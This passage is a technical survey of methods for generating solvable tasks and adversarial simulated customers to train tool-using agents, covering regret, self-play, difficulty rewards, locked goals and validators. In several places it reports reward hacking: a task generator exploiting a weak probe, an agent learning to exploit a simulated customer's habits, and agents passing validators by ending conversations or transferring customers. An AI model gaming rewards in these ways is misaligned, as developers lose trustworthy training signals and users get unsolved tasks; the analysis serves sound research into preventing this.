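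Replacing the reference agent with a recent copy of the learner lets the check accept harder requests, but the copy may have lost some older skill. It is safer to keep several agents and accept a request if any of them satisfies it reliably, though this requires more conversations and gives more chances for an agent to pass by luck.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) already keeps such a collection, though for another purpose. A language model writes both environments and policies as Python programs. After each round, COvolve runs every stored policy in every stored environment and finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate. An environment is solvable if some stored policy solves it, so the same results could be used to filter environments for solvability.

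The environment generator in *COvolve*, however, is a minimax adversary, because it searches for the environment where the current mixture does worst. If an unsolvable environment were included, every mixture would have a worst score of zero, and the rule could no longer rank them. Sygkounas and colleagues use handwritten checks to exclude unsolvable mazes, and mention regret as an alternative for future work.

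### Regret against the learner's starting point

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, compare a learner with a frozen reference in a different way. Their learner is a planner for self-driving cars, and the reference is the planner as it was before this training. In the first stage, a traffic model learns to turn one or two nearby cars into attackers that lower the reference planner's score for progress and safety. The researchers then freeze the traffic model and train the planner against it. For an attack $b$ in scene $s$, the *reference-relative regret* is

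$$\Delta_s^b(\theta) = U_s^b(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - U_s^b(\pi_\theta)$$

where $U$ is the score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference planner and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. Each scene has a one-car attack and a two-car attack, and training gives extra weight to whichever has the higher regret. It does so with *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. Suppose the two-car attack has a probability of 0.2 and the higher regret, and $\tau$ is 0.4. The worst 40 per cent then contains all the two-car cases and an equal share of one-car cases, so each attack gets half the weight.

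As in PAIRED, the subtraction corrects for scenes that are hard for any planner. But this regret can't measure how much the planner could still improve, because it starts at zero in every scene and becomes negative wherever the planner improves. A positive value means that the planner has gotten worse in that scene.

In the headphone example, if the reference is the learner's starting version and the learner's success rate with customer B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, B's regret becomes −0.3. C, D and E stay at zero, so a generator rewarded for this regret would stop producing B as soon as the learner began to improve. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't reward their traffic model for regret, but their weighting has a similar weakness within a scene. When the planner has learned to escape one attack and no planner could escape the other, the inescapable attack has the higher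 regret.

The traffic model is a minimax adversary with limits. It may use at most two attackers, and it takes realism into account when selecting them. When it controlled the traffic for seven planners, their mean score fell from 70.24 to 67.46. This small drop suggests that most scenes remained drivable, although it doesn't establish that for any single scene.

Training helped most in difficult traffic. On hard scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, with traffic that doesn't react to the car, the planner's score rose from 77.45 to 80.05. On random scenes with the same non-reactive traffic, it rose by 0.01. On InterPlan-LongTail, a set of rare and highly interactive scenes, it rose from 34.89 to 40.70. Without the tail weighting, the score on the hard nuPlan scenes was 77.40, about the same as before training. The comparison of training objectives doesn't include a version that uses the plain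 score instead of regret, so the gain can't be attributed to regret in particular.

Freezing the adversary seems to have helped. When Nie and colleagues trained the planner and the traffic model together, one of three runs failed, the score on the hard scenes was 78.30, and the computation took 2.35 times as long. A developer of simulated users might reasonably try the same order, first training the users against a frozen agent and then training the agent against frozen users.

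### A proposer that must do the task first

In *asymmetric self-play*, the generator and the reference agent are a single player. This proposer, called Alice, sets a goal by carrying it out, and a solver called Bob then tries to achieve it. The method comes from *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). A later version for robot arms, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), works as follows:

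1. Alice and Bob each get a copy of the same environment.
2. Alice moves the objects around, and the state at the end of the turn becomes Bob's goal.
3. Bob tries to reach that state within a time limit and earns a reward for success.
4. Alice earns a reward if Bob fails.

The game continues until Alice has set five goals or proposes an invalid one. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) writes Alice's reward as

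$$R^A = \mathbb{1}\big[d(s_T^B, g) \ge \epsilon\big]$$

where $g$ is the goal, $s_T^B$ is the state that Bob ends in, $d$ is the distance between them and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. This is the minimax reward, but Alice can't collect it by proposing a state that Alice has never reached.

Bob can also learn from a failure. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that Alice's movements show Bob a way to the goal. An ordinary filter offers the same benefit if the developer saves the reference agent's successful runs. *It Takes Four to Tango* notes that the goals in asymmetric self-play can't go beyond what Alice can explore and learn. That limit can rise, though, because Alice keeps training.

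The method guarantees less when chance plays a part. If Alice knocks a block and it happens to land on its edge, the final state is possible, but neither player may be able to produce it again, because even repeating Alice's exact movements would usually fail.

In the shop example, Alice would start from a copy of the database and make some changes with the agent's tools, and the result would become the customer's hidden goal. This would prove only reachability. C, D and E would all pass, because the tools can make all those exchanges. It would not prove disclosure, because Alice never has to find out what a customer wants. To prove disclosure, Alice would have to play the agent's side of the conversation with only the agent's information, which amounts to using a reference agent again.

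*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts the game to text. The proposer writes a question on a set topic, such as arithmetic, and the solver answers it. But the proposer can write a question that it can't answer, so there is no equivalent of the demonstration that showed Alice's goals were achievable. Simulated customers based on this idea would need a demonstration that their requests can be met, in addition to the competition between proposer and solver.

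### Mixed results from the learner itself

A developer may not need a reference agent for requests that the learner sometimes satisfies, because one success shows that the request can be satisfied and one failure shows that the learner hasn't mastered it. A common score for such requests is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. *No Regrets* (2024) calls this score *learnability*. It is zero for requests that the learner always or never satisfies and highest when $p$ is one half. Earlier researchers derived it for two simple learning settings, in which choosing the task with the highest score greedily maximises the learner's expected improvement.

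*No Regrets* compares the scores that existing curriculum methods use with both success rate and learnability, and goes on to select tasks by learnability directly. A short calculation shows how a regret estimate can end up tracking the success rate. With the pass/fail reward assumed earlier, the score from prioritized level replay equals $p(1-p)$ if the value network is accurate. If the network predicts $v$ throughout instead, the expected score is

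$$p(1-v)$$

Suppose the network can't distinguish the five headphone customers and predicts their average, 0.34, for all of them. The score is then proportional to $p$. A gets 0.59, D 0.33 and B 0.20, so the program mostly replays A, the customer the learner has nearly mastered.

Calculating $p(1-p)$ from the learner's actual results removes the dependence on the value network, and it requires no extra attempts if the learner was going to try the request anyway. Sampling error remains, as with the reference filter. Eight attempts at a request with a success rate of 0.1 produce at least one success and one failure only 57 per cent of the time. The learner is usually weaker than a reference agent, so this check misses more of the fair requests.

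Its mixed results also can't expose D. The study behind *GenEnv*, whose simulator writes new tasks for an agent, gives a mathematical argument for aiming at one half. In a simple policy-gradient setting, with $g$ for the update from one attempt, it proves that

$$C_{\min}\, p(1-p) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big] \le C_{\max}\, p(1-p)$$

provided that the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions has a similar average squared size after successes and failures. The updates are thus largest, on average, for tasks of medium difficulty. But a large update need not point anywhere useful. With D, the agent succeeds half the time whatever it does, so the updates cancel out on average.

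### GenEnv's reward for medium difficulty

The target success rate $\alpha$ in *GenEnv* is 0.5. If the agent succeeds on $k$ of $n$ tasks, the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$ and the simulator's reward is

$$R_{\text{env}}(\hat p) = \exp\big(-\beta(\hat p - \alpha)^2\big)$$

with $\beta$ controlling how quickly the reward falls away from the target. When training the simulator, the program discards any batch whose rate differs from the target by more than 0.1. The band in *SPADE* has a similar purpose.

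However, the $n$ tasks are variations on one another, so the rate doesn't come from repeated attempts at a single task. A batch can earn the full reward by mixing trivial tasks with impossible ones. The untrained version of the simulator generates four variations per batch, and at that size only batches with exactly two successes pass the filter. Two copies of A and two of C produce that result 81 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for four copies of B. A developer of simulated customers should therefore run the same customer repeatedly before treating mixed results as evidence of solvability.

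The researchers also prove that the reward eventually ranks tasks correctly by their distance from the target. If two tasks differ by $\delta$ in that distance, and the agent attempts each at least $n$ times, the chance of a wrong ranking is at most

$$4\exp\Big(-\frac{2}{9}\,\delta^2 n\Big)$$

For A and B, $\delta$ is 0.2, and this bound falls below 5 per cent at 493 attempts per customer, though the true error does so with far fewer. In any case, the theorem concerns difficulty, and D is exactly at the target.

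*GenEnv* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use, planning and question answering, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Most of the gain came from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, which rose from 14.2 to 54.5, and BFCL, a test of function calling, which rose from 7.0 to 41.8. *GenEnv* also beat a simulator that wrote new tasks throughout but received no training, by 12.3 per cent. This comparison is a better test of the difficulty reward.

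The agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 0.138, then stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6 for most of training. The tasks required longer answers over time, so they probably got harder. The researchers did not report how many tasks were unsolvable, and we can't infer that number from a steady average. The simulator also did not play a customer who replies to the agent, so applying these results to simulated users is an extrapolation.

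### Replacing the attempts with a prediction

Measuring a success rate for every proposed task is slow. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that a single attempt at a software repair can take tens of minutes. Their method, PROPEL, runs the solver on a collection of generated tasks once, in advance. A small classifier, called a *probe*, then learns to predict from the generator's internal activations whether a task falls in the target band. During training, the generator's reward comes from the probe, which needs only one pass through a frozen copy of the generator. Tasks that fail a basic validity check receive a fixed penalty.

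For mathematics and coding puzzles, the band covers tasks that the solver gets right one, two or three times out of eight. Because this band is below one half, it gives some protection against D. The learner succeeds with B at a rate of 0.3, so B falls in the band 75 per cent of the time, while D does so only 36 per cent of the time. But a customer with four secret colours, whom any agent satisfies one time in four, falls in the band more often than B, at 79 per cent.

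PROPEL roughly doubled the share of coding puzzles in the band, from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3 to 12.6 per cent for a 7-billion one. Training the generator on real attempts by the smaller solver raised the share to only 14.0 per cent and took 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 to prepare the probe. The 14.0 per cent figure has no error estimate, so the evidence that PROPEL needs fewer attempts is stronger than the evidence that it produces a larger share of puzzles in the band.

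For software repairs, the generator put bugs into working programs, and the solver had up to three valid attempts at each. The results by repository show what else increased:

| Generator | Always fixed | Sometimes fixed | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, familiar repositories | 61.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| After training, familiar repositories | 18.4% | 26.6% | 54.9% |
| Before training, new repositories | 72.1% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
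| After training, new repositories | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

For each bug in the band, the trained generator wrote about two on familiar repositories that the solver never fixed, up from about 0.8 before training. The solver could probably have fixed some of these with more attempts, since a solver with a 30 per cent chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Every bug also had a solution, because undoing the generator's change would make the tests pass again. Requests from a generator of customers aren't guaranteed to have a solution, so the same drift towards requests that the solver never satisfies could lead the generator to C.

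The probe was a weak classifier to begin with. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 59 to 66 per cent across the five combinations of task and solver, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The generator learned to produce tasks that the probe rated highly, including false positives, which were valid tasks outside the true band. With the smaller solver, the share of coding puzzles on a single topic, sorting order, rose from 32 per cent before training to about 74 per cent after it.

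Wolf and colleagues collected the false positives and trained a second probe to recognise them. In a single new run, they rewarded the generator with the lower of the two probes' scores. The share of puzzles on the most common topic returned to 32 per cent, and 15.3 per cent of the puzzles fell in the band, about halfway between the shares for the untrained generator and the generator trained with the first probe alone. When the second probe was the only reward, the generator turned to easy text puzzles, and the solver got 88.6 per cent of the generator's puzzles right on all eight attempts.

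Correcting false positives in this way would not remove customers like D. When such a customer's results fall in the band, the training data label it a useful request, so a more accurate probe would recommend it more reliably.

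## Goals proved achievable before the conversation starts

Instead of having a reference agent attempt each request, a developer can carry out the task first and write the request afterwards, as in asymmetric self-play. For a customer who wants black headphones, the construction goes as follows:

1. The program loads a database in which the customer has received white headphones and the shop has black ones in stock.
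2. It executes the tool calls that find the customer, read the order and make the exchange. If any call returns an error, it discards the sequence.
3. It saves the resulting database as the validator's target.
4. A language model writes the customer's instruction from the difference between the two databases.
5. The program restores the first database and locks the instruction, the target and the validator.

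The lock prevents an adversarial user from pairing a request with the wrong final state, and such a mismatch is one way to create customer E, who wants a forbidden exchange. The adversary can still choose which locked goal to pursue and how to behave in conversation. The systems below use versions of this construction to produce training data or tests. None of them trains a user to make the agent fail, so only argument supports using it against an adversary.

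### Two pipelines from 2025

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, built such a pipeline for the shop and airline of τ-bench. Their program draws the tools as a graph, with a link between two tools if the first can supply an argument for the second and the policy allows the pair. Random walks through the graph suggest combinations of tools. A language model then proposes an instruction for the customer, the calls that would fulfil it and the information the customer should hear. Each proposal goes through three checks:

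- The program executes the calls in a copy of the environment and records every change to the database.
- Python tests written from the policy look for violations, including calls that break a rule only in combination.
- A committee of language models compares the recorded changes with the instruction and votes on whether they are correct and complete.

The committee is there because executing the calls doesn't test the instruction's wording. If the calls exchange the headphones for black ones but the instruction asks for blue, every call still succeeds.

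When a proposal fails, the generator receives the reasons and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70 per cent of proposals passed, compared with 28 per cent without it. Some of that increase may come from wording whose flaws the committee missed.

The program creates longer requests by joining validated tasks, then repeats the policy tests on the combined calls. Two individually harmless tasks can conflict, for example if one returns an order and the other cancels it.

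GPT-4o then attempted each task up to three times with a simulated customer, and the researchers kept the successful conversations. They report a success rate of 67 per cent. This last step is a lenient reference-agent check. It would reject C, who never identifies the order, but it would accept D, who has a secret colour, 87.5 per cent of the time, because one success in three attempts is enough.

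The largest model that Prabhakar and colleagues trained solved 56.2 per cent of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They also trained it on other tool-use data, so the gain doesn't come from these tasks alone.

A model can write the validator too. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a model explores the tools and then writes an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases. The program keeps the task only if the solution passes the function and all three failure cases fail it. The failure cases rule out a validator that accepts everything, which would pass a test based on the solution alone.

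Three failure cases are a weak test of a validator, however. If a validator wrongly accepts one in five plausible mistakes, three independent cases will miss the fault about half the time. The cases here aren't independent, because the same model writes both the validator and its tests, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own tasks, and its average success rate across four environments rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2 to 44.9 per cent. The rate rose from 8.9 to 13.0 per cent in τ-bench's shop environment and from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent in its airline environment. The evidence for customer service is therefore much weaker than the average suggests.

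### CoVe starts from records

In *CoVe*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive goals from a database without executing a solution. Their program samples *constraints*, such as cancelling a particular order or returning a particular item, from an invented database in the style of τ²-bench. They argue that each task must be solvable because its constraints refer to records that exist. But a task can refer to existing records and still be unsolvable, for example if the headphones have not yet been delivered or the black ones are out of stock. The sampler would have to check such conditions itself, whereas executing the calls would reveal any conditions that the tools enforce.

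CoVe does more for disclosure. Customers rarely remember order numbers, so the program replaces exact identifiers with descriptions and checks that each description has only one match:

- The customer's account becomes an email address, or a name and postcode.
- The order becomes a few of the items in it, provided that none of the customer's other orders contains the same combination.
- The payment method becomes its type, sometimes with the brand or last four digits of a card.
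- The address becomes the default one or one from an earlier order, along with the city.

The simulated customer reveals these details gradually. If the agent asks for an order number the customer doesn't have, the customer describes the order's contents instead. Customer C can't arise as long as the user model follows these instructions.

After the conversation, a rule-based validator checks the agent's tool calls against the original constraints. It accepts any valid way of reaching the required outcome. For instance, the agent may cancel an order directly or cancel every item in it, if the policy treats the two as equivalent. The validator also deducts points for changes that no constraint requires. For supervised training, the researchers keep only conversations with a perfect score.

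The share they discarded depended heavily on which model played the customer:

| Simulated customer | Airline, discarded | Shop, discarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 72.8% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.2% | 14.9% | 26.0% |

Weaker simulators often mistook a clarifying question for the end of the task and stopped the conversation. If both models received the same mix of goals, at most 26 per cent of the goals were impossible, so at least 35 of the 61 percentage points that the pipeline discarded with Qwen were failures on achievable goals.

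Training on 12,000 of the remaining conversations raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks from 32.6 to 51.2 per cent. Training on 5,000 raised it to 44.7 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the same number of APIGen-MT conversations. Different agents and simulators produced the two datasets, so the difference can't be attributed to the checks alone.

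Using the validator as a reward for reinforcement learning was less successful. It raised the untrained model to 40.7 per cent but lowered the model already trained on conversations from 51.2 to 46.9 per cent. Chen, Gong and colleagues blame the simulator, for which they could afford only Qwen at this stage. An achievable goal is of little use for training if the simulated customer ends the conversation before the agent can achieve it.

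### LOGIGEN explores first

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates a business's policy and database as well as the user's request. A language model called the Architect expands a short list of rules into a full policy, then writes database tables and *triggers*. A trigger is code that the database runs whenever a record changes, so it can block a forbidden change whichever tool the agent uses. A second model, the Set Designer, fills the database with awkward cases, such as a trip that is one booking short of the limit.

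The goal comes from an exploration by two further models, a client and a consultant. The consultant can read the database and the policy.

1. The consultant lists what the client could achieve from the current state.
2. The client picks a goal and describes it in ordinary words.
3. The consultant looks up the identifiers and attempts the changes.
4. If a trigger blocks a change, the consultant explains why and suggests an alternative.
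5. The program saves the final database as the target and turns the conversation into an instruction for a new simulated customer, leaving out tool names and internal identifiers.

Zeng and colleagues call this forward synthesis. They criticise pipelines that invent a request to fit a successful sequence of calls, because those pipelines rarely include blocked actions that the agent has to recover from. In LOGIGEN, the client chooses a goal before the consultant acts, but the target still comes from what the two models achieved, so the same proof of reachability applies.

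Their cost analysis gives a success rate for each stage:

| Stage | Success rate | Average cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | 68.5% | 1.22 |
| Set Designer | 72.8% | 1.61 |
| Exploration | 99.3% | 1.24 |
| Conversation between a teacher agent and a simulated customer | 74.2% | 1.43 |

If the first two rates are independent, about half of the attempts to build an environment fail. Each finished environment supplies about ten tasks. Exploration almost never fails, partly because the two models can switch to an alternative when a trigger blocks their first choice, so the 99.3 per cent doesn't measure how many of the resulting instructions are fair. The teacher's conversations are a better test of fairness, although the 26 per cent that failed include the teacher's own mistakes.

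A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 40.7 to 77.5 per cent on τ²-bench after training on 20,000 successful conversations. A version trained on 3,000 conversations and then with reinforcement learning reached 79.5. These are large gains, but the teacher model scores 80.4. The experiments compare training methods without varying how the tasks were made, so they can't show how much the triggers or the exploration contributed.

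Another experiment suggests that an agent can learn to exploit the habits of the model playing its simulated customer, even when the locked goals and their validators are sound enough to reward real database changes. Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with a customer whose replies varied little and another with a more varied customer. The first agent's training reward rose faster. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score in the shop peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with the original customer stayed high.

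Triggers are also reliable only if the code is correct. In Zeng and colleagues' travel example, a trip may have at most two hotel bookings. The trigger compares a stored counter with that limit, but the printed code updates the counter only when a booking's status changes, not when the agent adds a booking. So an agent could apparently add a third hotel, and an explored solution could include it.

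Other rules can't be written into such triggers. The same travel policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before each change, but the database doesn't record that confirmation. It also doesn't record who is in the conversation, so a trigger would allow E's exchange on a sister's account.

### The script that never asks

An executed solution, like Alice's demonstrations in asymmetric self-play, proves only that the tools can reach the final state. Customer C passes every check on the tool calls because the solution script already contains the order number, which C will never give the agent.

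LOGIGEN's exploration is somewhat safer, because the consultant works from the client's descriptions. But the new customer's instruction omits details from the original conversation, possibly including the one that identified the order. A developer can rule this out only by requiring the solution to get every private fact from something the new customer will say.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, do this by starting from a complete task and removing facts. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with about 475 functions, and each already has a program that solves it. A researcher might change "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" to "return the shirt I bought last week" and make sure that the customer bought several shirts that week. The missing detail goes into a record of questions and answers:

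$$\mathcal{K} = \{(q_1,a_1), (q_2,a_2), \ldots, (q_n,a_n)\}$$

The record $\mathcal{K}$ contains what the user knows and the agent must ask for. A task can have three types of gap. The request may be ambiguous, it may be impossible as stated, or it may require the user's approval before the agent goes ahead. When the request is impossible, the record holds an alternative, such as the right email address for a colleague. Of the benchmark's 516 tasks, 306 have one type of gap and 210 combine two or three.

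The researchers then change the solution program so that it asks the user for the missing facts. During the check, the program receives the recorded answers directly, without a language model playing the user. The task is valid only if this solution passes all the tests. In the headphones example, the record would include both the order number and the colour rule. If the developer forgot the order number, the solution could not make the exchange.

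The check works only if the solution uses the answers. A script with a hard-coded order number would pass even with an empty record. AppWorld makes hard-coding harder by using one solution program for several versions of a task, with different names, items or amounts. A developer of simulated customers could likewise change the secrets and rerun the same script.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues also tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 with a user who refused to provide any information, with the normal user, and with all the recorded answers in the agent's prompt.

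| Type of task | User refuses | Normal user | Answers in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Impossible as stated | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Approval needed | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

The refusing user resembles customer C. The databases and tests are the same in all three columns, and every task has a working solution, yet the agent completes only 12.8 per cent of tasks when the user won't talk. The higher rate on ambiguous tasks may reflect lucky guesses, as with D. For the normal user, a success counts only if the agent also asked for every recorded fact, so the true gap between the first two columns may be larger.

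### When the agent words its question differently

An agent won't word its questions exactly as they appear in the record, so the simulated user has to match them by meaning. Before replying, it checks whether the agent's message matches a recorded question. If so, it gives the recorded answer in natural language. Otherwise it tells the agent to decide for itself, ask something else or give more details.

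In one example, the user wants two white T-shirts, and the recorded question states that only one is available. The agent instead reports that the shop doesn't have two in stock and asks how to proceed. The user model treats this as a match and lists other acceptable colours in order of preference. It could reasonably give no useful answer to a vague question, such as whether the user has any further instructions, but the agent can then ask again more precisely.

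The researchers reviewed 312 replies from tasks with one type of gap and judged 4 (1.3 per cent) wrong. When they changed the model that played the user, the agent's overall score varied between 39.2 and 44.5 per cent. The matching seems reliable with a user model that has no incentive to obstruct the agent.

An adversarial user does have a reason to find no match. In AppWorld-UL, the same model decides whether a question matches and writes the reply, so an adversary could learn to reject every match and make every customer behave like C. The developer could have a separate, frozen model do the matching and let the adversary choose only the wording of the answer. A final check would confirm that the reply contains the recorded fact. These precautions are untested, but the match records that AppWorld-UL already keeps would make violations easy to count.

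Building the record by hand takes time. The researchers took about six hours to design, implement and verify each change to a task. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) automated a related process to produce 3,000 shopping tasks for 200 versions of a shop. Their program samples a connected group of tools, creates the records those tools need and works through a solution. It lists the facts the agent must obtain at each step, and the simulated customer moves on only once the agent has them.

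The program builds its tasks separately for each version, so it doesn't rely on a tool that an update has removed. A locked goal from an older version would need a new check. But the facts in this system come from the shop's tools, so a developer would still have to add a record of what only the customer knows.

### Errors in the goal and the validator

A locked goal can still be wrong. The commonest difficulty is probably that several final states would satisfy the customer, while the validator accepts only one. LOGIGEN compares every table $T$ in two databases and counts the rows that appear in one but not the other:

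$$\text{DIFF}(s_a, s_b) = \sum_{T} \big|\text{rows}(T, s_a) \,\triangle\, \text{rows}(T, s_b)\big|$$

The comparison ignores technical details such as automatic record numbers and timestamps. The agent succeeds only if the difference from the target is zero.

In the printed travel task, a director wants a business-class flight for under $500 and a hotel from a preferred vendor for "around $250". If two preferred hotels cost $240 and $255, either fits the request, but the target contains only the one that happened to be chosen during exploration, so an agent that books the other fails.

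During reinforcement learning, it can also lose credit for that particular step. LOGIGEN measures progress at turn $t$ as

$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min\big(\text{DIFF}(s_t, s_{\text{target}}),\, \Delta_0\big)}{\Delta_0 + \epsilon}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the difference at the start and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose the two new bookings are the only required changes, so $\Delta_0$ is 2. Booking the right flight raises progress from 0 to about 0.5. Booking the other suitable hotel then leaves one missing row and one extra row, so progress falls back to 0. The training algorithm subtracts the lost 0.5 from that turn's advantage, which teaches the agent to avoid a perfectly good booking.

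The developer can remove the ambiguity by asking for the cheapest preferred hotel, much as B's colour rule leaves only one correct exchange. If the wording is deliberately vague, the validator has to accept every suitable hotel. AppWorld's tests take this second approach. They check for required and unwanted changes without requiring a particular sequence of steps.

The user's instructions can also conflict with the validator. CoVe's prompt allows the customer to adjust or compromise on requirements during the conversation, but the validator still checks the original constraints. If the customer agrees to keep an item that was due for return, the validator fails the agent for following that decision.

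Reference answers can be wrong even when the calls run without errors. If a model misreads a price, its solution might choose the second-cheapest item, and the validator would reject every agent that finds the cheapest. A validator can also accept agents that fail the task. When the correct response is to refuse a request and the validator checks only that the database hasn't changed, an agent that ends the conversation immediately earns the full reward.

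*VerifierBench* (2026) measures such errors in model-written validators. An agent receives a task and its environment, writes a validator, and may test drafts on solutions it writes itself. The benchmark then freezes the validator and runs it on correct and incorrect solutions that the agent has never seen. These test cases don't depend on the validator author's understanding of the task, unlike the failure cases of Zhou and colleagues. A developer could do the same by having one person or model write the validator and another write the test cases.

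Tasks written by people have errors too. Yao and colleagues examined 40 τ-bench failures and found faulty instructions in 4 of them. If those 40 are typical, faulty instructions account for a tenth of the agent's 39 per cent failure rate in the shop, or about 4 per cent of all its attempts there. The sample is small and is compatible with anything from 1.5 to 9 per cent. The estimate applies to the original shop tasks, which τ²-bench later refined along with the airline tasks, as Zeng and colleagues note. It also leaves out conversations that the validator wrongly accepted.

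An adversary rewarded for the agent's failures would choose faulty goals far more often than chance, which also makes those goals easier to find. A developer can log which goals the adversary chooses most often, have a person or a strong reference agent attempt those first, and withdraw any that prove faulty.

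## Changing how the user behaves while holding the goal fixed

After a developer fixes the goal, the starting database and the validator, an adversarial user can still vary its behavior. It can give facts in an awkward order, change the subject or lose patience. The target database is still reachable with the tools, but the request stays solvable only if the user keeps to its goal and gives the agent the information it needs in time.

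### Simulators that lose track of the goal

Ordinary simulators often fail at this even with no incentive to obstruct the agent. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, examined about fifty conversations in which two small models played the customer. They sorted the departures from the goal into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
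|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | Asks to return two items instead of returning one and exchanging the other |
| Contradiction | 23% | Invents credit card details that the customer is supposed not to have |
| Wrongful ending | 21% | Leaves before the agent has replied, or never leaves |
| Poor use of length | 12% | Runs out of turns before booking every flight |
| Wrong priorities | 11% | Keeps pursuing one unachievable part and neglects the rest |

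Any of these can make the agent fail through no fault of its own. To prevent them, Mehri and colleagues use *goal-state tracking*. A language model splits the goal into parts and updates the status of each part after every exchange. Facts about the customer and rules of conduct start aligned and switch permanently to misaligned at the first breach. Preferences become aligned once the user expresses them. Objectives start incomplete and can become complete, or attempted if the user did enough but something outside its control, such as a mistake by the agent, prevented success.

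Larger simulators also failed on 10 to 40 per cent of these parts. Showing a simulator the latest statuses before each reply improved its success rate by up to 5.4 per cent. Training it on conversations produced this way, and then using reinforcement learning with the statuses as a reward, raised the gain to as much as 14.1 percentage points.

Tracking measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, but those instructions may be unfair. One rule of conduct in τ-bench describes a private person who reveals little. A simulator that applies this rule to the email address, name and order number will withhold all three. It then becomes customer C, who never identifies the order, while still following its instructions. Customer E, who wants a forbidden exchange, also gets a good record, because E asks, the agent refuses, and tracking records the objective as attempted.

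### Difficult customers written by hand

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, added four kinds of difficult behaviour to a simulator that tracks its goal:

- **Unavailable service.** A model adds three sentences to the goal that ask for things the tools can't do, such as choosing a window seat on a train.
- **Tangents.** The user adds remarks that have nothing to do with the task, and complains if the agent ignores them.
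- **Impatience.** The user may get angry when the agent reports a failure or is slow to act on the facts it has. The chance of this rises each time.
- **Incomplete messages.** The user writes in terse fragments or sends a message before finishing it.

Shim's program also makes sure that the agent receives the necessary facts. If the program cuts off a message, the tracker marks the missing facts as unsent so that the user gives them later. If the user tries to leave early, the program makes it give the remaining facts first. A judging model then checks the finished conversation, and the program regenerates it if the user left out something essential, so C would not pass.

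The unavailable-service customer differs from the others because its goal changes. The validator still checks for the original bookings, so the agent should decline the extra request and complete the rest. The test is fair if the customer accepts the refusal, but if a traveller won't take the train without a window seat, the agent can't make the required booking.

Shim and colleagues also left out 8 of the 165 τ-bench tasks because the correct outcome was a transfer to a human. Agents transferred difficult customers too readily, so they could have succeeded on these tasks just by giving up.

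### StressSim searches for difficult behaviour

Sharma and colleagues replace the hand-written behaviours with an automatic search. The simulated user in their system, StressSim, has three parts, each run by a language model:

1. The **tracker** splits the goal into sub-goals and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
2. The **planner** reads the goal, the conversation and the statuses. It decides which facts the next message should give, what it should ask, what tone it should take, whether it should contain a deliberate mistake, and whether the conversation should end.
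3. The **speaker** turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan, so it can't reveal facts that the planner held back.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. The simulator supplies the hidden goal separately, and the search prompt forbids writing the task's concrete facts into those instructions. So the adversary can control when and how the customer asks for something, but it has no direct way to replace the goal.

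Judging models apply six tests to each conversation. The first is *information coverage*: the user must state or agree to every necessary item before the agent supplies it. The other five concern behaviour:

- The user sounds like a plausible customer.
- The user does not contradict earlier statements.
- The user does not deliberately block progress once the agent has clarified matters.
- The user does not repeat requests or complaints excessively.
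- The user is genuinely trying to achieve the goal.

A conversation is valid, written $C = 1$, only if it passes all six. With $S_j$ equal to 1 if the agent completed the $j$th of $m$ sub-tasks, the adversary's score is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1-C)$$

The main experiments use a penalty $\beta$ of 5. The adversary's highest possible score is 0, for a valid conversation in which the agent completes nothing. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of invalid conversations lowers the adversary's score as much as a five-point fall in sub-task completion raises it.

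For the five headphone customers, each with a single sub-task, the invented success rates give these expected scores:

| Customer | Share of conversations invalid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, states everything | 0 | −0.9 |
| B, if the necessary facts always come up | 0 | −0.3 |
| B, if the learner fails only by never asking | 0.7 | −3.8 |
| C, never identifies the order | 1 | −5.0 |
| D, has a secret colour | 0.5 | −3.0 |
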